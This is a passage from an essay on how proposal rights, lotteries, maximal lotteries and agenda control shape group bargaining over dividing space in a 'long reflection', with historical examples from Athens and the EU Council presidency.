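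Lotteries are a reasonable way to allocate things that people can't share, but the participants could divide galaxies equally. Ali and colleagues note that if everyone is equally risk-averse, an equal division gives everyone better prospects than a fair lottery for unequal shares.

Some participants might not mind the risk. Someone who wants the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible may think 1% of the galaxies is no better than a 1% chance of all of them. But someone who wants her own community to survive, or wants some part of space to stay untouched, would much rather have a small share for certain.

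The members could reduce the role of luck by holding many draws. Suppose they split space into 1,000 equal parts and bargain over each one separately, with a new draw each time. Each of the 101 members would make about ten of the successful proposals, and a typical member's total share of space would differ from an equal share by about 16%. With a single draw, the typical difference is about five times an equal share. This works only if the members treat the parts separately. If they traded votes across parts, they would in effect be bargaining over the whole again.

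### Knowing who comes next

Baron and Ferejohn's formula depends on nobody knowing who will win the next draw. Suppose A, B and C have to divide 100 units by majority vote, and all get nothing if they fail to agree within two rounds. A proposes first, and everyone knows that B will propose second. If A's proposal fails, B can take practically everything, since rejecting B's proposal would leave everyone with nothing. C therefore expects nothing from the second round and will support A in return for one unit or less, which leaves A with at least 99.

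The same thing happens without a last round. Suppose members expect the next proposer to keep at least half. The others will then get at most half between them, and the current proposer can seek votes from people who won't propose next. If δ is 0.9, she has to give them at most 45% of the total, so she keeps at least 55%. But the next proposer will be in the same position, so members should expect her to keep at least 55% too. The current proposer then has to give her supporters at most 40.5% and keeps at least 59.5%. Repeating the argument brings her share ever closer to 100%.

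Ali and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose a proposal needs q of n votes, where q is less than n. If the group can always rule out at least q members as the next proposer, the first proposer gets everything. This is true however patient the members are, with or without a deadline. When there is no deadline, the proof assumes that members ignore past proposals and votes, as in Baron and Ferejohn's model.

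Strict rotation rules out every member but one as the next proposer, so it meets this condition under any voting rule short of unanimity. In the model, the group accepts the first proposal and the other turns never come, so guaranteeing everyone a turn doesn't make rotation fairer than a lottery. A lottery also meets the condition if the organizers announce each winner one round early, perhaps to give her time to prepare.

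Less obvious information can have the same effect. For example, a random draw might select the next chair, who will let one of her known political allies propose. Members who learn the chair's name a round early can rule out everyone except those allies as the next proposer. In a group of 101 under majority rule, this lets the first proposer take everything, provided no chair has more than 50 possible choices.

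Partial information has a smaller effect. The table gives the first proposer's approximate share in a large group when members lose almost nothing from delay. These shares apply if the members who can't propose next are chosen at random in each round and the rest are equally likely to propose.

| Members ruled out as next proposer | Share under majority rule | Share under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
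| None | 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 60% | 38% |
| 40% | 75% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% |
| Two-thirds | 100% | 100% |

It also matters whom the rule excludes. In *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative Bargaining*, Kim considers a lottery in which nobody can win again until everyone has had a turn. Like rotation, this guarantees everyone a turn, but it doesn't reveal the order in advance. Kim finds that the proposer gets a smaller share than in Baron and Ferejohn's model, even if everyone is perfectly patient.

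A group of three shows why. If two proposals have failed, the remaining member proposes. Another failure would start a new cycle, in which each member expects a third of the total, so she offers one of the others a third and keeps two-thirds. The other two are equally likely to get that offer, so each expects a sixth. In the second round, the proposer can therefore win the vote of the member who has already proposed by offering her a sixth, and keep five-sixths.

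In the first round, each of the two members still waiting for a turn has an even chance of being that second proposer. Each can therefore expect an average share of five-twelfths if the first proposal fails, so the first proposer must offer one of them that much to win a vote. She keeps seven-twelfths, or 58%, compared with 67% when every draw includes everyone. A proposer has to offer more for a vote when she is excluded from the next draw, and less when potential supporters are excluded.

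A dislike of inequality might not protect the group from the first proposer when members know who will propose next. Ali and colleagues consider members who are unhappy when others have more than they do. A member who rejects an unequal offer risks getting nothing from the next proposer, which she would dislike at least as much. The first proposer's share therefore still approaches 100% as members become more patient.

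A generous default might not help either. Ali and colleagues consider simple majority voting with a deadline, where members know who will propose next and hardly mind waiting. If there are at least seven members and three rounds, the first proposer takes everything, even when the default would give everyone a substantial share. The proof requires the default shares to differ slightly, but they can be almost equal. Such a default would limit what the proposer could take if there were only one vote, but it doesn't when members expect other proposals to follow.

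### Replacing an accepted proposal

So far, the first successful proposal has ended the process, but participants in a long reflection would probably want to reconsider their decisions until they took an irreversible step. *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2006) studies a process like the one in which a single setter adapts her proposals before a known deadline. Each successful proposal again becomes the new default, but different members propose in different rounds, and the last proposer has the most power.

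The main example is a group choosing public projects, each of which benefits one member and imposes costs on everyone. Suppose there are five members, and each project is worth 10 units to the member it benefits and costs every member about 1 unit, with small differences that prevent ties. Member E proposes last.

In the last round, E needs two votes besides her own. Whatever the default is, the result will include her project and at most two others, so at least two members will get no project. These members still have to pay for whatever the group approves, so they want it to approve as little as possible. In earlier rounds, they and E form a majority for any proposal that will eventually lead to E's project alone. Bernheim and colleagues prove that the group ends up approving only E's project if at least four of the five members can propose, or if E can propose more than once.

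| Process | E's net gain | Net gain of two members | Net gain of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group never meets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E makes the only proposal | 7 | 7 | −3 |
| At least four members propose, E last | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| The group approves all five projects | 5 | 5 | 5 |

E does better when the others can propose too. She has to include two other projects to win votes if she makes the only proposal, but none if nearly everyone has a turn before her. Letting more people propose leaves everyone except E worse off than if the group had never met, even though the process looks more inclusive.

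The last proposer has a similar advantage when a group divides a fixed amount. In the final round, she can give nothing to the better-off half of the other members and give the rest what they would get under the default. This takes at most half of the total, so she gets at least half even if nobody knew in advance that she would be last. If members know the order, her equilibrium share can be anything from half to everything, depending on how members vote when they are indifferent. If they always break ties in the same way, a last proposer in a group of 101 gets at least 98%, even with only two rounds.

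Randomizing the order gives little protection against the last proposer's power if members have some warning. Suppose there are 101 members whose projects all cost about the same, and a random order in which nobody proposes twice in a row. If members learn one round ahead who will propose, and learn by the start of the third-last round when the process will end, there is at least a 99% chance that only the last proposer's project survives. If they have no warning about either, the last proposer may lose this power. Bernheim and colleagues say that examples of this are easy to construct, but leave open how far such uncertainty can limit the last proposer's power.

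Spreading the right to propose works much better on questions that have a Condorcet winner. Bernheim and colleagues prove that if a majority of members each have at least one turn to propose, the Condorcet winner becomes the final result whatever the default was. Suppose that 51 members of a group of 101 can propose, and that the process would otherwise end with some other plan. At least 51 members prefer the Condorcet winner to that plan, and they must include at least one of the 51 proposers. Once she proposes the Condorcet winner, no later proposal can displace it.

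Taking turns or drawing lots to propose would stop incumbents from keeping all their resources by never allowing a vote. If the median participant wanted a transfer of 80 and a majority of participants could propose, someone would propose 80 and it would pass. But if participants also had to decide who would receive the transferred resources, there might be no Condorcet winner, and the advantage would then go to whoever proposed last.

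### Changing proposers without a known end

Kalandrakis (2004), in *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game*, analyses bargaining with no last round. Three players divide a new dollar in every period. A random draw selects the proposer, and if her proposal fails, the players divide the dollar as they did in the previous period. In the equilibrium he finds, each new proposer soon takes the whole dollar.

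Suppose the default gives 70 cents to player 1, 30 cents to player 2 and nothing to player 3. If player 1 or player 2 wins the draw, she can propose to take everything. Player 3 agrees because she has nothing to lose now and would benefit if she won a later draw, when the other player with nothing would be just as easy to win over. If player 3 wins the current draw instead, she offers player 2 the same 30 cents and keeps 70.

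So in each period there is a two-thirds chance that someone takes everything, and the average wait for this to happen is one and a half periods. If all three players start with something, it may take another period to reach a division that leaves one of them with nothing. In an early version of the analysis, Kalandrakis puts the longest expected wait at two and a half periods, whatever the original division and however patient the players are.

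These results lie outside the uncovered set, where small committees mostly ended up in experiments that had them choose points on a plane. Kalandrakis also contrasts them with an earlier result by the political scientist David Baron, in which the same procedure gradually moves the group towards the median member's ideal on a question with a single scale. As with Bernheim and colleagues' results, changing the proposer leads to moderate outcomes on one kind of question and extreme outcomes on another.

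When the players divide a new dollar each time, the extreme divisions average out to about a third for each player. In a long reflection, however, people might renegotiate a provisional division for centuries and then make it permanent, in which case whoever had made the last successful proposal would keep everything.

Ending the process at random wouldn't prevent this, although Kalandrakis doesn't discuss that case. If each round has the same chance of being the last, members weigh each division by the probability that it will be final. This is mathematically equivalent to discounting each period's income, so the same equilibrium applies.

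Players' fear of being the next target can restrain a single permanent setter when the process ends at a random time. That fear is weaker when proposers change, because a player who helps to strip someone of what they have today might win tomorrow's draw, and would then need only the votes of people who have nothing.

The table compares the results for a group dividing a fixed amount by majority vote, when delay costs little.

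| Does acceptance end the process? | Do members know who will propose next? | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The first proposer gets at least half |
| Yes | Yes | The first proposer gets everything |
| No, but there is a last round | No | The last proposer gets at least half |
| No, but there is a last round | Yes | The last proposer gets nearly everything in a large group |
| No, and there is no known end | No | Each proposer soon takes everything (three members) |

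### Unequal chances to propose

All these lotteries give everyone the same chance to propose, but an organizer could give some people better odds. In *Proposal Rights and Political Power* (2006), Kalandrakis studies a model like Baron and Ferejohn's, where the process ends once a proposal is accepted. He proves that for any division of the total, some set of chances to propose gives members that division as their expected shares. This holds for any voting rule in which adding supporters never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. A group could therefore give everyone an equal vote and still distribute power in any way by adjusting the chances to propose.

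One example in the working paper has three players, including a dictator whose vote alone decides whether a proposal passes. But if she proposes only about 3% of the time, she can expect a ninth of the total, while the others can expect four-ninths each. When one of them proposes, the dictator accepts a twelfth because her own turn is unlikely to come soon and she would lose a lot by waiting.

This example depends heavily on how much value the dictator loses to delay, which is a quarter per round. If she lost only 1% per round, the same chance of proposing would give her an expected share of about 76%. In a long reflection, the loss from delay might be very small compared with the value of the billions of years that could follow. A veto would then be worth far more than in the example, and a convener would have to skew the odds much further to offset it.

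Changing the voting rule can't always offset an unequal right to propose, so the converse of the theorem doesn't hold. A world convention that negotiated carefully over votes but left the recognition rule to its officials could therefore lose much of what it had gained. Even an equal lottery requires a decision about who gets a ticket, and digital copies would be as much of a problem here as they are in voting.

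### Evidence from the laboratory

Experiments support the prediction that proposers have an advantage, but suggest that it is smaller than the model predicts. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) compared two versions of Baron and Ferejohn's model. Under the closed rule, the group votes on each proposal as it stands, as in the model above, while under the open rule another member can offer an amendment first. Under both rules, proposers got more than their supporters, but they took less than predicted and shared more equally with them.

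As participants gained experience with the closed rule, they increasingly gave money only to the members whose votes they needed, as the model predicts. So participants who treated their supporters fairly didn't necessarily treat everyone else fairly. The open rule produced more equal divisions, but agreement took longer.

Concern for other people could explain part of the gap, as it seemed to in Sauermann's committee experiments. Participants may also reject offers they find insulting, even when accepting would pay better. Either could happen in a long reflection. But experiments in dividing modest sums don't show how generous someone would be with half of all galaxies at stake, especially if she believed her moral view was correct and the others' were disastrous.

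There is less evidence from real legislatures. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler's judgement that congressional committees appear to meet the conditions under which the first proposer takes everything, but they don't claim that real proposers take everything.

### Designs that limit the proposer

If the participants are dividing resources and acceptance is final, they should draw each proposer immediately before she proposes. They could publish the odds and hold the draw in public so that anyone could check it, as long as nobody learned the result early. A public draw at the last moment avoids two problems that Ali and colleagues point out: opaque procedures are vulnerable to corruption, and announcing proposers in advance can concentrate power.

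This still leaves the proposer with half under majority rule, but requiring more votes reduces her share. By the same reasoning as before, if a proposal needs q votes and members lose nothing by waiting, she gives q − 1 members 1/n each and keeps 1 − (q − 1)/n. The table compares this with strict rotation for 101 members.

| Votes needed | Proposer's share with a last-minute draw | Proposer's share with strict rotation |
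|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50.5% | 100% |
| 68 | 33.7% | 100% |
| 91 | 10.9% | 100% |
| 101 | 1.0% | About 1% |

Under strict rotation, requiring more votes doesn't help until the rule becomes unanimity, whereas with a last-minute draw every additional required vote helps. But each one also means a smaller group can block an agreement, which makes the default more important. The model assumes that everyone gets nothing until the group agrees. A participant who was happy with the default, such as someone who wanted space left untouched, would have little reason to sell her vote.

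Promises can also help. Ali and colleagues note that if the next proposer could bind herself to an equal division, members would reject a greedy offer from the current one. Everyone entering the draw could sign such a promise beforehand. But a proposer who could choose her own promise would have an incentive to favour herself, so the group would have to write the promise and be able to enforce it.

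A right to amend proposals also offers protection. Baron and Ferejohn found that it makes results more equal when nobody knows who will propose next. Ali and colleagues show that if people do know, the proposer shares only with the member who has the first chance to amend, and each gets half when both are patient.

Ali and colleagues therefore designed a stronger version. A random draw selects several members, and a proposal comes to a final vote only if each of them in turn declines to amend it. If k members can amend and nobody loses anything by waiting, the proposer and each of the k members get 1/(k + 1), so with four such members the proposer keeps a fifth. If everyone else in a group of 101 can amend, each person gets an equal share, even when the group knows who will propose and amend next.

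This protection depends on people being free to rewrite the proposal. Many legislatures allow only amendments that stay close to the original. Suppose an amendment may change members' shares by no more than 10 percentage points, counting gains and losses together. Ali and colleagues show that the first proposer can then keep 95% in one equilibrium, even if everyone else has the right to amend. A limit on the size of changes can slow an agenda setter who is trying to move a group away from the centre, but here it protects an extreme proposal from correction.

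## Leaving the choice of comparisons to chance

A randomly chosen proposer still has an advantage because she decides what to propose. A group could instead pick the plans it compares at random, so that nobody acts as agenda setter. People would still vote, but no one could build a series of proposals that leads to the outcome she wants.

### Random proposals in the spatial model

McKelvey's theorem shows how far a series of majority votes can move a group from its starting plan. In *Limiting distributions for continuous state Markov voting models*, Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel (1984) study what happens when nobody controls which plans are compared. At each step, the group replaces its current plan with one drawn at random from those that a majority prefers to it.

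Without a Condorcet winner, this process never settles, because some plan always beats the current one. But the share of time it spends in each part of the space approaches a fixed pattern, called the limiting distribution. Ferejohn and colleagues prove that under majority rule this distribution is concentrated around the centre of the voters' ideal points, and they calculate bounds on how tightly. If the voters' positions are close to an arrangement that would produce a Condorcet winner, the process spends most of its time near the centre. Cycles still connect all the plans, but Ferejohn and colleagues conclude that such chaos is "not probabilistically significant".

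If the yolk has a radius of zero, the plans that beat the current one are exactly those closer to the centre. They fill a disc with the current plan on its edge. If the draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the disc, the new plan will on average be two-thirds as far from the centre as the old one. Feld and colleagues explain that with a larger yolk, there are two heart-shaped curves, one inside the other. Every plan inside the inner curve beats the current plan, and every plan outside the outer curve loses to it. When the current plan is far out compared with the yolk's radius, both curves are close to the edge of the disc, so most draws still lead inwards.

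Random draws tend to move the group towards the centre even when the three voters are at the corners of a triangle, where the yolk is large. Suppose each draw picks a plan at random from a 20-by-20 square around the middle plan, and the group keeps its current plan if the new one loses. Only about 0.5% of the plans in the square beat the middle plan, so the group would keep it for about 180 draws on average. The plan that the agenda setter reached after four votes, 6.8 from the centre, loses to about 36% of the plans in the square, so the group would keep it for about three draws. Most of the plans that beat it are closer to the centre.

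The agenda setter moved 1.95 away from the centre with her first proposal. A random draw would produce a winning plan at least that far out only about once in 100,000 attempts, so random draws would very rarely follow a path like hers.

Dividing a fixed amount is different, because there may be no stable centre. With three groups, a third of all possible divisions give two of the groups more than an equal share, so a random draw would often displace equality. Equality is much safer with 101 members. If every division is equally likely, a few members get a lot in a typical draw, so only about 37 get more than an equal share. A majority of 51 is extremely unlikely to gain.

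But this protection depends on the kind of divisions that chance produces. If each proposal instead took everything from one randomly chosen member and shared it among the others, it would beat equality by 100 votes to 1.

### Maximal lotteries

When the list of plans is short, the group can also give each plan a probability and then draw the winner. A maximal lottery is one way to choose the probabilities. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Kreweras first considered such lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn independently proposed them and studied them in more detail in 1984.

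Let m(i, j) be the share of voters who prefer plan i to plan j, minus the share who prefer j to i. A lottery gives each plan j a probability p(j). The lottery is maximal if, for every plan i,

the sum over all plans j of p(j) × m(i, j) ≤ 0.

No plan would have a positive average margin of victory against plans drawn from the lottery.

In the cycle over plans A, B and C, each plan beats one rival by a third of the votes and loses to the other by a third. If the lottery gives each plan a probability of one third, these wins and losses cancel out, so the lottery is maximal. If it instead gave A a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, plan C, which beats A and loses to B, would have an average margin of 1/3 × 1/2 − 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 against it. That lottery chooses A too often to be maximal.

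The probabilities can also be unequal. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) gives an example with 900 voters and four options, here called P, Q, R and S.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | P | Q | R | S |
| 300 | R | P | Q | S |
| 225 | S | Q | R | P |

P beats Q by 450 votes, Q beats R by 300, and R beats P by 150. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so P gets 1/3, Q gets 1/6 and R gets 1/2. S loses to each of the others, so it gets zero probability, even though a quarter of the voters like it best.

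If there is a Condorcet winner, a plan that beats every other plan in a head-to-head majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it, and nothing is left to chance. The lottery also needs no voting order, so when majority preferences form a cycle, the convener can't decide the winner by bringing one plan in last.

### The urn process

Somebody could collect everyone's rankings and calculate the maximal lottery, but the participants would have to trust whoever did so. Brandl and Brandt designed a process that approximates it with an urn full of balls, each labelled with one of the plans. In an ordinary round:

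1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls from the urn.
2. She says which of the two plans she prefers, and that plan is the round's decision.
3. She relabels the losing ball with the name of the winning plan.
4. She puts both balls back.

Each round has a small probability that someone will instead draw a single ball, label it with a randomly chosen plan and return it.

In the cycle, suppose most of the balls carry the label A. Two-thirds of voters prefer C to A, so C gains balls whenever voters compare the two. Once C is common, B gains on it, and A then gains on B. The mix of labels circles around one third each, and the rare random changes gradually bring it closer to that even split.

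These changes also bring back labels that have disappeared. Without them, every label but one would eventually vanish from the urn, and the process would be stuck with that plan forever. If the changes are too rare for the number of balls, the urn still has only one label most of the time. Brandl and Brandt prove that if the changes are rare enough, and the urn has enough balls for that rate, its contents are close to a maximal lottery most of the time. The average of the decisions also ends up close to a maximal lottery. Both results hold for any starting mix.

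For the three-way cycle, they simulated an urn of 5,000 balls that all started with the same label. Over 500,000 rounds, the shares of the three labels approached one third each and then mostly stayed close to that. At one round a minute, 500,000 rounds would take just under a year.

The process is much faster when there is a Condorcet winner. In one simulation with 900 voters and 50 balls, the Condorcet winner's label was on at least 90% of the balls in all but three rounds from round 177 onwards. By round 177, the process had consulted only 160 voters. The number of voters doesn't affect the speed, so nine million voters with the same pattern of preferences could have produced the same result.

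This is attractive for a long reflection because people can join, leave or change their minds, and the urn will start moving towards the maximal lottery for the group's new preferences. Nobody has to rank every plan, either. A voter who cares only about the current round has no reason to lie, but one who looks further ahead may be able to influence the urn by misreporting her preferences.

### Adding copies of a plan

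If the group drew one plan at random from a list, a convener who wanted plan A could add near-copies of it. If the list had two other plans, adding one copy would give A and its copy half the chances, and adding nine would give A and its copies ten out of twelve.

Maximal lotteries prevent this. If everyone ranks the copy next to the original, the two share a probability of one third, and B and C keep a third each. Plan D, the version of B that wastes a tenth of space, gets no probability because everyone prefers B. Under the successive procedure, far-sighted voters could end up choosing D.

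A small change to the urn would remove the protection. Brandl and Brandt note that if the urn starts with equal numbers of each label and the voters never relabel balls, the decisions follow a different rule, called proportional Borda. The table applies their formula to the cycle with one added copy of A, assuming that half the voters prefer the copy to the original.

| Method | A or its copy | B | C |
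|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one plan from the list | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Urn without relabelling | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Maximal lottery | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The protection covers only copies in this sense. Adding an option that some people rank far from the original can change the other plans' probabilities.

### One draw for a permanent decision

The urn process works best for a group that makes many decisions, because its guarantee applies only to their average. A single round can produce a bad decision, even a plan that everyone likes less than some other plan. For an irreversible step, the group would do better to run the process for a long time without acting on the results, and then draw one plan.

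That draw could still give a group its worst plan forever, and in the cycle each group has a one-in-three chance of getting it. A maximal lottery uses only people's rankings, so it gives the same probabilities whether a group finds its last choice slightly disappointing or catastrophic. Whichever plan came up, two-thirds of participants would prefer one particular alternative. Some of them would want to draw again, and they could do so at any time before the step became irreversible. The lottery would settle the question only if participants had bound themselves to accept the result.

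The best argument for a lottery in this case is that the cycle is symmetrical. Each plan is one group's first choice, another's second and another's third. Any method that always picked plan A would have to depend on something besides people's preferences, such as the order of the votes, which somebody would control. A lottery at least gives each plan an equal chance.

People may still refuse to accept a choice made by chance. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes an earlier judgement that maximal lotteries are fair, but that society might not accept "such an extensive reliance on chance" in public decisions. The same passage recommends consulting the public first. Resistance would presumably be stronger if the decision were permanent.

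### Reading the probabilities as shares

If what the group is deciding about can be divided, the group could avoid gambling the whole on one result by giving each plan a share equal to its probability of winning. In the cycle example, the participants would settle a third of space under the common scheme, divide another third among separate communities, and leave the rest alone.

But carrying out a third of a plan may achieve much less than a third of its value. Someone who thinks that settling space is wrong would still see people settle two-thirds of it. Settlers might also expand into the region set aside as wilderness, so somebody would have to guard the boundaries, perhaps for billions of years.

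The shares would not necessarily be proportional to support either. If A and C are the only two plans and 51% of people prefer A, then A is the Condorcet winner and gets all of space, so a minority that hoped for 49% of it would get none.

Once the probabilities become shares, a majority may also want different shares. Suppose each group values space under its favourite plan at 2 points per unit, space under its second choice at 1 point and the rest at nothing. Equal shares give every group 1 point. If the shares of A, B and C changed to 40%, 45% and 15%, group 1 would get 1.25 points, group 2 would get 1.05 and group 3 would get 0.70. Groups 1 and 2 would vote for the change, and other majorities could then propose further changes. The same problem can arise with the lottery itself if people judge it by its average result, because the lottery is maximal only with respect to comparisons between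 whole plans.

### What the convener still controls

A random process can only choose from the plans it is given. If a convener who wants A leaves out C, A faces only B, which it beats. A maximal lottery's chance of choosing A then rises from a third to 100%, without anyone manipulating the draw.

One remedy is to let any participant add plans. *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) shows how the right to add options changes the result of a vote. In one example, the majority preferences of three voters form a cycle over x, y and z, with x as the status quo. If the agenda contains only x and z, z wins. A voter who prefers x to z can add y, which defeats z and then loses to x.

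In Dutta and colleagues' model, people add options to the agenda as long as somebody expects to gain from it. They prove that under an order-independent voting rule that never picks an option when everyone prefers another one on the agenda, the result is the same as if every option had been included. Their model covers rules that choose a single option, so the proof doesn't apply directly to lotteries. The model also assumes that the possible plans are known. In a long reflection, people may not have thought of the best plan yet, so an open list may still leave out plans worth considering.

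The convener can also influence a random process by setting the odds of each draw. Suppose the group keeps one of the three plans at a time, and each new plan drawn replaces it if it wins a majority vote. The convener gives A and B a 45% chance each of being drawn, and C a 10% chance. Only C can displace A, so A lasts ten draws on average, while B and C each last just over two. In the long run, A is in force about 69% of the time, compared with a third if all three plans were equally likely to be drawn. She has helped A by making C unlikely to be drawn, even though A is no more likely to be drawn than B.

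The urn process is less sensitive to such choices. Its starting mix doesn't matter, and Brandl and Brandt say their results still hold if some random changes are more likely than others. But a plan that never entered the urn could not win.

The convener's choice between versions of the urn can also affect each plan's chance of winning. If everyone votes on each pair of balls and the majority's choice wins, the size of the majority has no effect. In the example with 900 voters, P, Q and R would then each have a one-third chance, down from a half for R.

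The convener also writes the descriptions voters see when comparing two plans, so framing can affect a random process as much as any other. And if she can watch the urn and choose when to make the final draw, she can wait until its contents happen to favour her plan. Fixing the date in advance, or choosing it at random, would prevent this.

### Choosing a rule for choosing rules

The convener's most basic choice may be whether to use a lottery at all. She could let the participants vote on the procedure, but they would need a procedure for that vote, and another for choosing that procedure. They have to start with some rule they haven't chosen.

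Voting on the procedure can repeat the original disagreement. Suppose people vote sincerely on the plans, and three voting orders would lead to A, B and C respectively. If each group prefers the order that produces the plan it likes better, majority preferences will cycle over the orders just as they do over the plans.

Adding the lottery to the list of procedures can break this cycle. In a vote between the lottery and the order that leads to A, group 1 supports the order because A is its favourite, and group 2 supports the lottery because A is its last choice. Group 3, which ranks A second, decides the vote. If it judges the lottery by its average result, it will support the lottery when it values A at less than halfway between its worst plan and its best. If the same is true of all three groups and their second choices, the lottery beats every fixed order and is the Condorcet winner among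 the procedures.

If people instead value their second choice at more than halfway between their last and first choices, each order beats the lottery, and the three orders remain in a cycle. A maximal lottery over the procedures would pick each order with probability one third. This again gives each plan one chance in three, so in this example it doesn't matter whether the group draws a plan directly or a procedure.

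Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, offer a more general way to think about the regress. They ask whether a society would keep its rules if it used them to decide whether to change them. In an earlier version of the paper, the rule is the number of votes needed to change the status quo. Such a rule is self-stable if no alternative would get enough votes under that rule to replace it.

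Some groups have no self-stable rule. Suppose five people are deciding how many votes a change should require, which may be less than a majority. Three want to require two votes, the other two want to require three, and everyone prefers numbers closer to their ideal. If the rule is two votes, the two people who want three can change it. Under a three-vote rule, the other three can change it back. Everyone would vote to replace a rule of one, four or five votes.

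Barberà and Jackson's later version separates the rule for ordinary decisions from the rule for amending the constitution. They call constitutions that use one rule for both "dangerously simplistic" and show that many societies have no self-stable constitution of this kind. If the two rules can differ, a self-stable constitution always exists.

In the group of five, requiring four votes for amendments would end the back-and-forth. If ordinary decisions needed two votes, only two people would want to amend the rule. If they needed three, three people would want to amend it, which is still one too few.

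This is only a partial answer to the regress. Barberà and Jackson argue that only self-stable constitutions will endure, but the group of five could keep either ordinary rule indefinitely, even though a majority prefers one of them. Whoever wrote the first constitution would have decided which rule the group kept. Similarly, the convener of a long reflection could write rules that the participants would never have chosen but could not gather enough votes to change.

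## Random and rotating agenda control in Athens, the EU Council and East Belgium

Ancient Athens used lots to choose the people who ran its Assembly's meetings. The European Union passes the chair of its Council from one country to the next every six months, and in East Belgium a panel of citizens drawn by lot chooses the topics for citizens' assemblies. These cases offer some evidence of what lotteries and rotation do in practice, although none closely matches the bargaining models. In all three, others besides the people who controlled the agenda could make proposals.

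### A new chairman every day

Aristotle, or one of his students, described the Athenian system of the fourth century BC in the *Constitution of the Athenians*. The Assembly, which any adult male citizen could attend, made the main decisions, and a Council of 500 prepared its business. The Athenians chose the councillors by lot, fifty from each of ten tribes. Each tribe's fifty presided for about a tenth of the year, in an order also drawn by lot. During its turn, the presiding section called four meetings of the Assembly and wrote the agenda for each.

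The section drew a new chairman by lot for each night and day. He kept the state seal and the keys to the sanctuaries that held the treasure and public records, and he could never hold the post again. The Council's year had 354 days, so about 71% of its members would serve as chairman.

Whenever the Council or Assembly met, the chairman drew nine presiders by lot to run the meeting, one from each tribe except his own, and then drew one of the nine as their president. They took over the programme, put each item to the meeting, judged the votes and could end the meeting. The people who wrote the programme therefore didn't control the debate, and nobody could know who would until the draw.

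Some of the rotation was easier to predict. Once nine tribes had taken their turns, everyone knew which would be next. On the last day of a 35-day turn, the chairman had to be one of the 16 members who had not yet served. But a chairman could do little with this advantage in one day. He had no time to lead the Assembly through a long series of votes, and the next day's chairman might want something else.

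The system also made bribery harder. Aristotle thought that money and influence corrupt small bodies more easily than large ones, and anyone who wanted to bribe the nine presiders could not know in advance whom to pay. Selection by lot did not guarantee fairness, however. The Council used to decide on plans for public buildings and the contract for making the robe of Athena, until the Athenians came to think it showed favouritism and gave the job to a jury, also chosen by lot.

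Athenian law limited what the presiding section could keep off the agenda. At one of the four meetings in each turn, the Assembly had to vote on whether officials should stay in office, and to consider the corn supply and the defence of the country. Another meeting was for petitions, and anyone who laid down an olive branch could speak about any matter, public or private. The other two meetings had to include three items on religion, three on heralds and embassies, and three on secular subjects.

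The Council still had a gatekeeping power, because the Assembly could not vote on anything the Council had not considered first. Anyone who got a motion passed in breach of this rule risked prosecution for an illegal proposal.

### Orators, generals and the coup of 411 BC

The Athenians elected their generals and the officials in charge of the military treasury and the festival fund, rather than choosing them by lot. Generals could be re-elected, so a successful one might influence policy for years, while the chairman changed daily.

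A lottery also could not make everyone equally persuasive. Aristotle describes two occasions when people's power came from speaking rather than from control over the programme. He writes that after the sea battle of Arginusae, in 406 BC, speakers stirred up the Assembly until it condemned the victorious generals in a single vote, even though some of them had taken no part in the battle. The philosopher Socrates, who then belonged to the presiding section, refused to put the motion to the vote, but his colleagues gave way. When Sparta later offered peace, a politician called Cleophon came to the Assembly drunk and wearing a breastplate, and persuaded the majority to refuse. Aristotle disliked popular leaders of this kind, so he may have exaggerated their influence.

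The coup of 411 BC is better evidence that the Council's control of the agenda mattered. After a disastrous expedition to Sicily, the Assembly elected a committee to draft emergency measures and invited anyone else to submit proposals. The committee first proposed that the presiding section be required to put to the vote any motion offered for public safety. It then abolished prosecutions for illegal proposals and threatened death for anyone who tried to bring one. It drew up a new constitution only after taking these steps. The resulting oligarchy dissolved the Council a month before the next one, also chosen by lot, was due to take office.

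The committee presumably started with these rules because they were in its way. Removing them let every citizen put forward a plan, which seemed to open up the agenda, but it also removed the main procedural protection against a hasty decision to end the democracy. Procedure was only part of the explanation. Aristotle thinks the majority was persuaded by the hope that Persia would more readily ally itself with an oligarchy.

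The men who planned the new regime also designed a council for later use, with a partly random agenda. The council would deal with sacred matters first, then heralds, embassies and everything else. Within that order, five members chosen by lot would draw lots to decide who could address the council first. Generals could raise matters of war at any time without a draw. An exception for emergencies is hard to avoid, but it gives extra power to whoever can declare an emergency.

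### The rotating chair of the EU Council

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the member states negotiate and adopt EU laws, usually together with the European Parliament. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposals. Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months each, on a schedule that governments publish years ahead, so everyone knows who will chair future rounds of talks.

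*The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge 2019) reviews research on the presidency. The most detailed account of its powers comes from the political scientist Jonas Tallberg, who argues that governments gave the presidency three jobs because they kept running into problems that none of them could solve alone. It manages the agenda, which would otherwise be overcrowded. It also brokers agreements when governments hide how much they would concede, and speaks for the Council in talks with outsiders.

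To do the second job, the chair holds private talks called "confessionals", in which governments reveal what they could accept. It also keeps the only working version of the text and writes the compromise proposals. A chair can use this information and its control of the text to favour its own country. For instance, it may present a self-serving proposal as the only one that could pass, and the other governments may not know enough to tell whether that is true.

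Norms restrain some uses of these powers more than others. The Council's handbook requires the chair to be neutral when it brokers a deal, but allows it to give priority to the subjects it cares about. Other governments have less reason to object to biased scheduling, since a hostile chair can delay a law by only six months. They have good reason to resist a biased text, and they can answer it with their own proposals. During one of its presidencies in the 1990s, Germany tried at the last minute to bring a pollution directive closer to its own standards. It met fierce resistance, although parts of its text survived.

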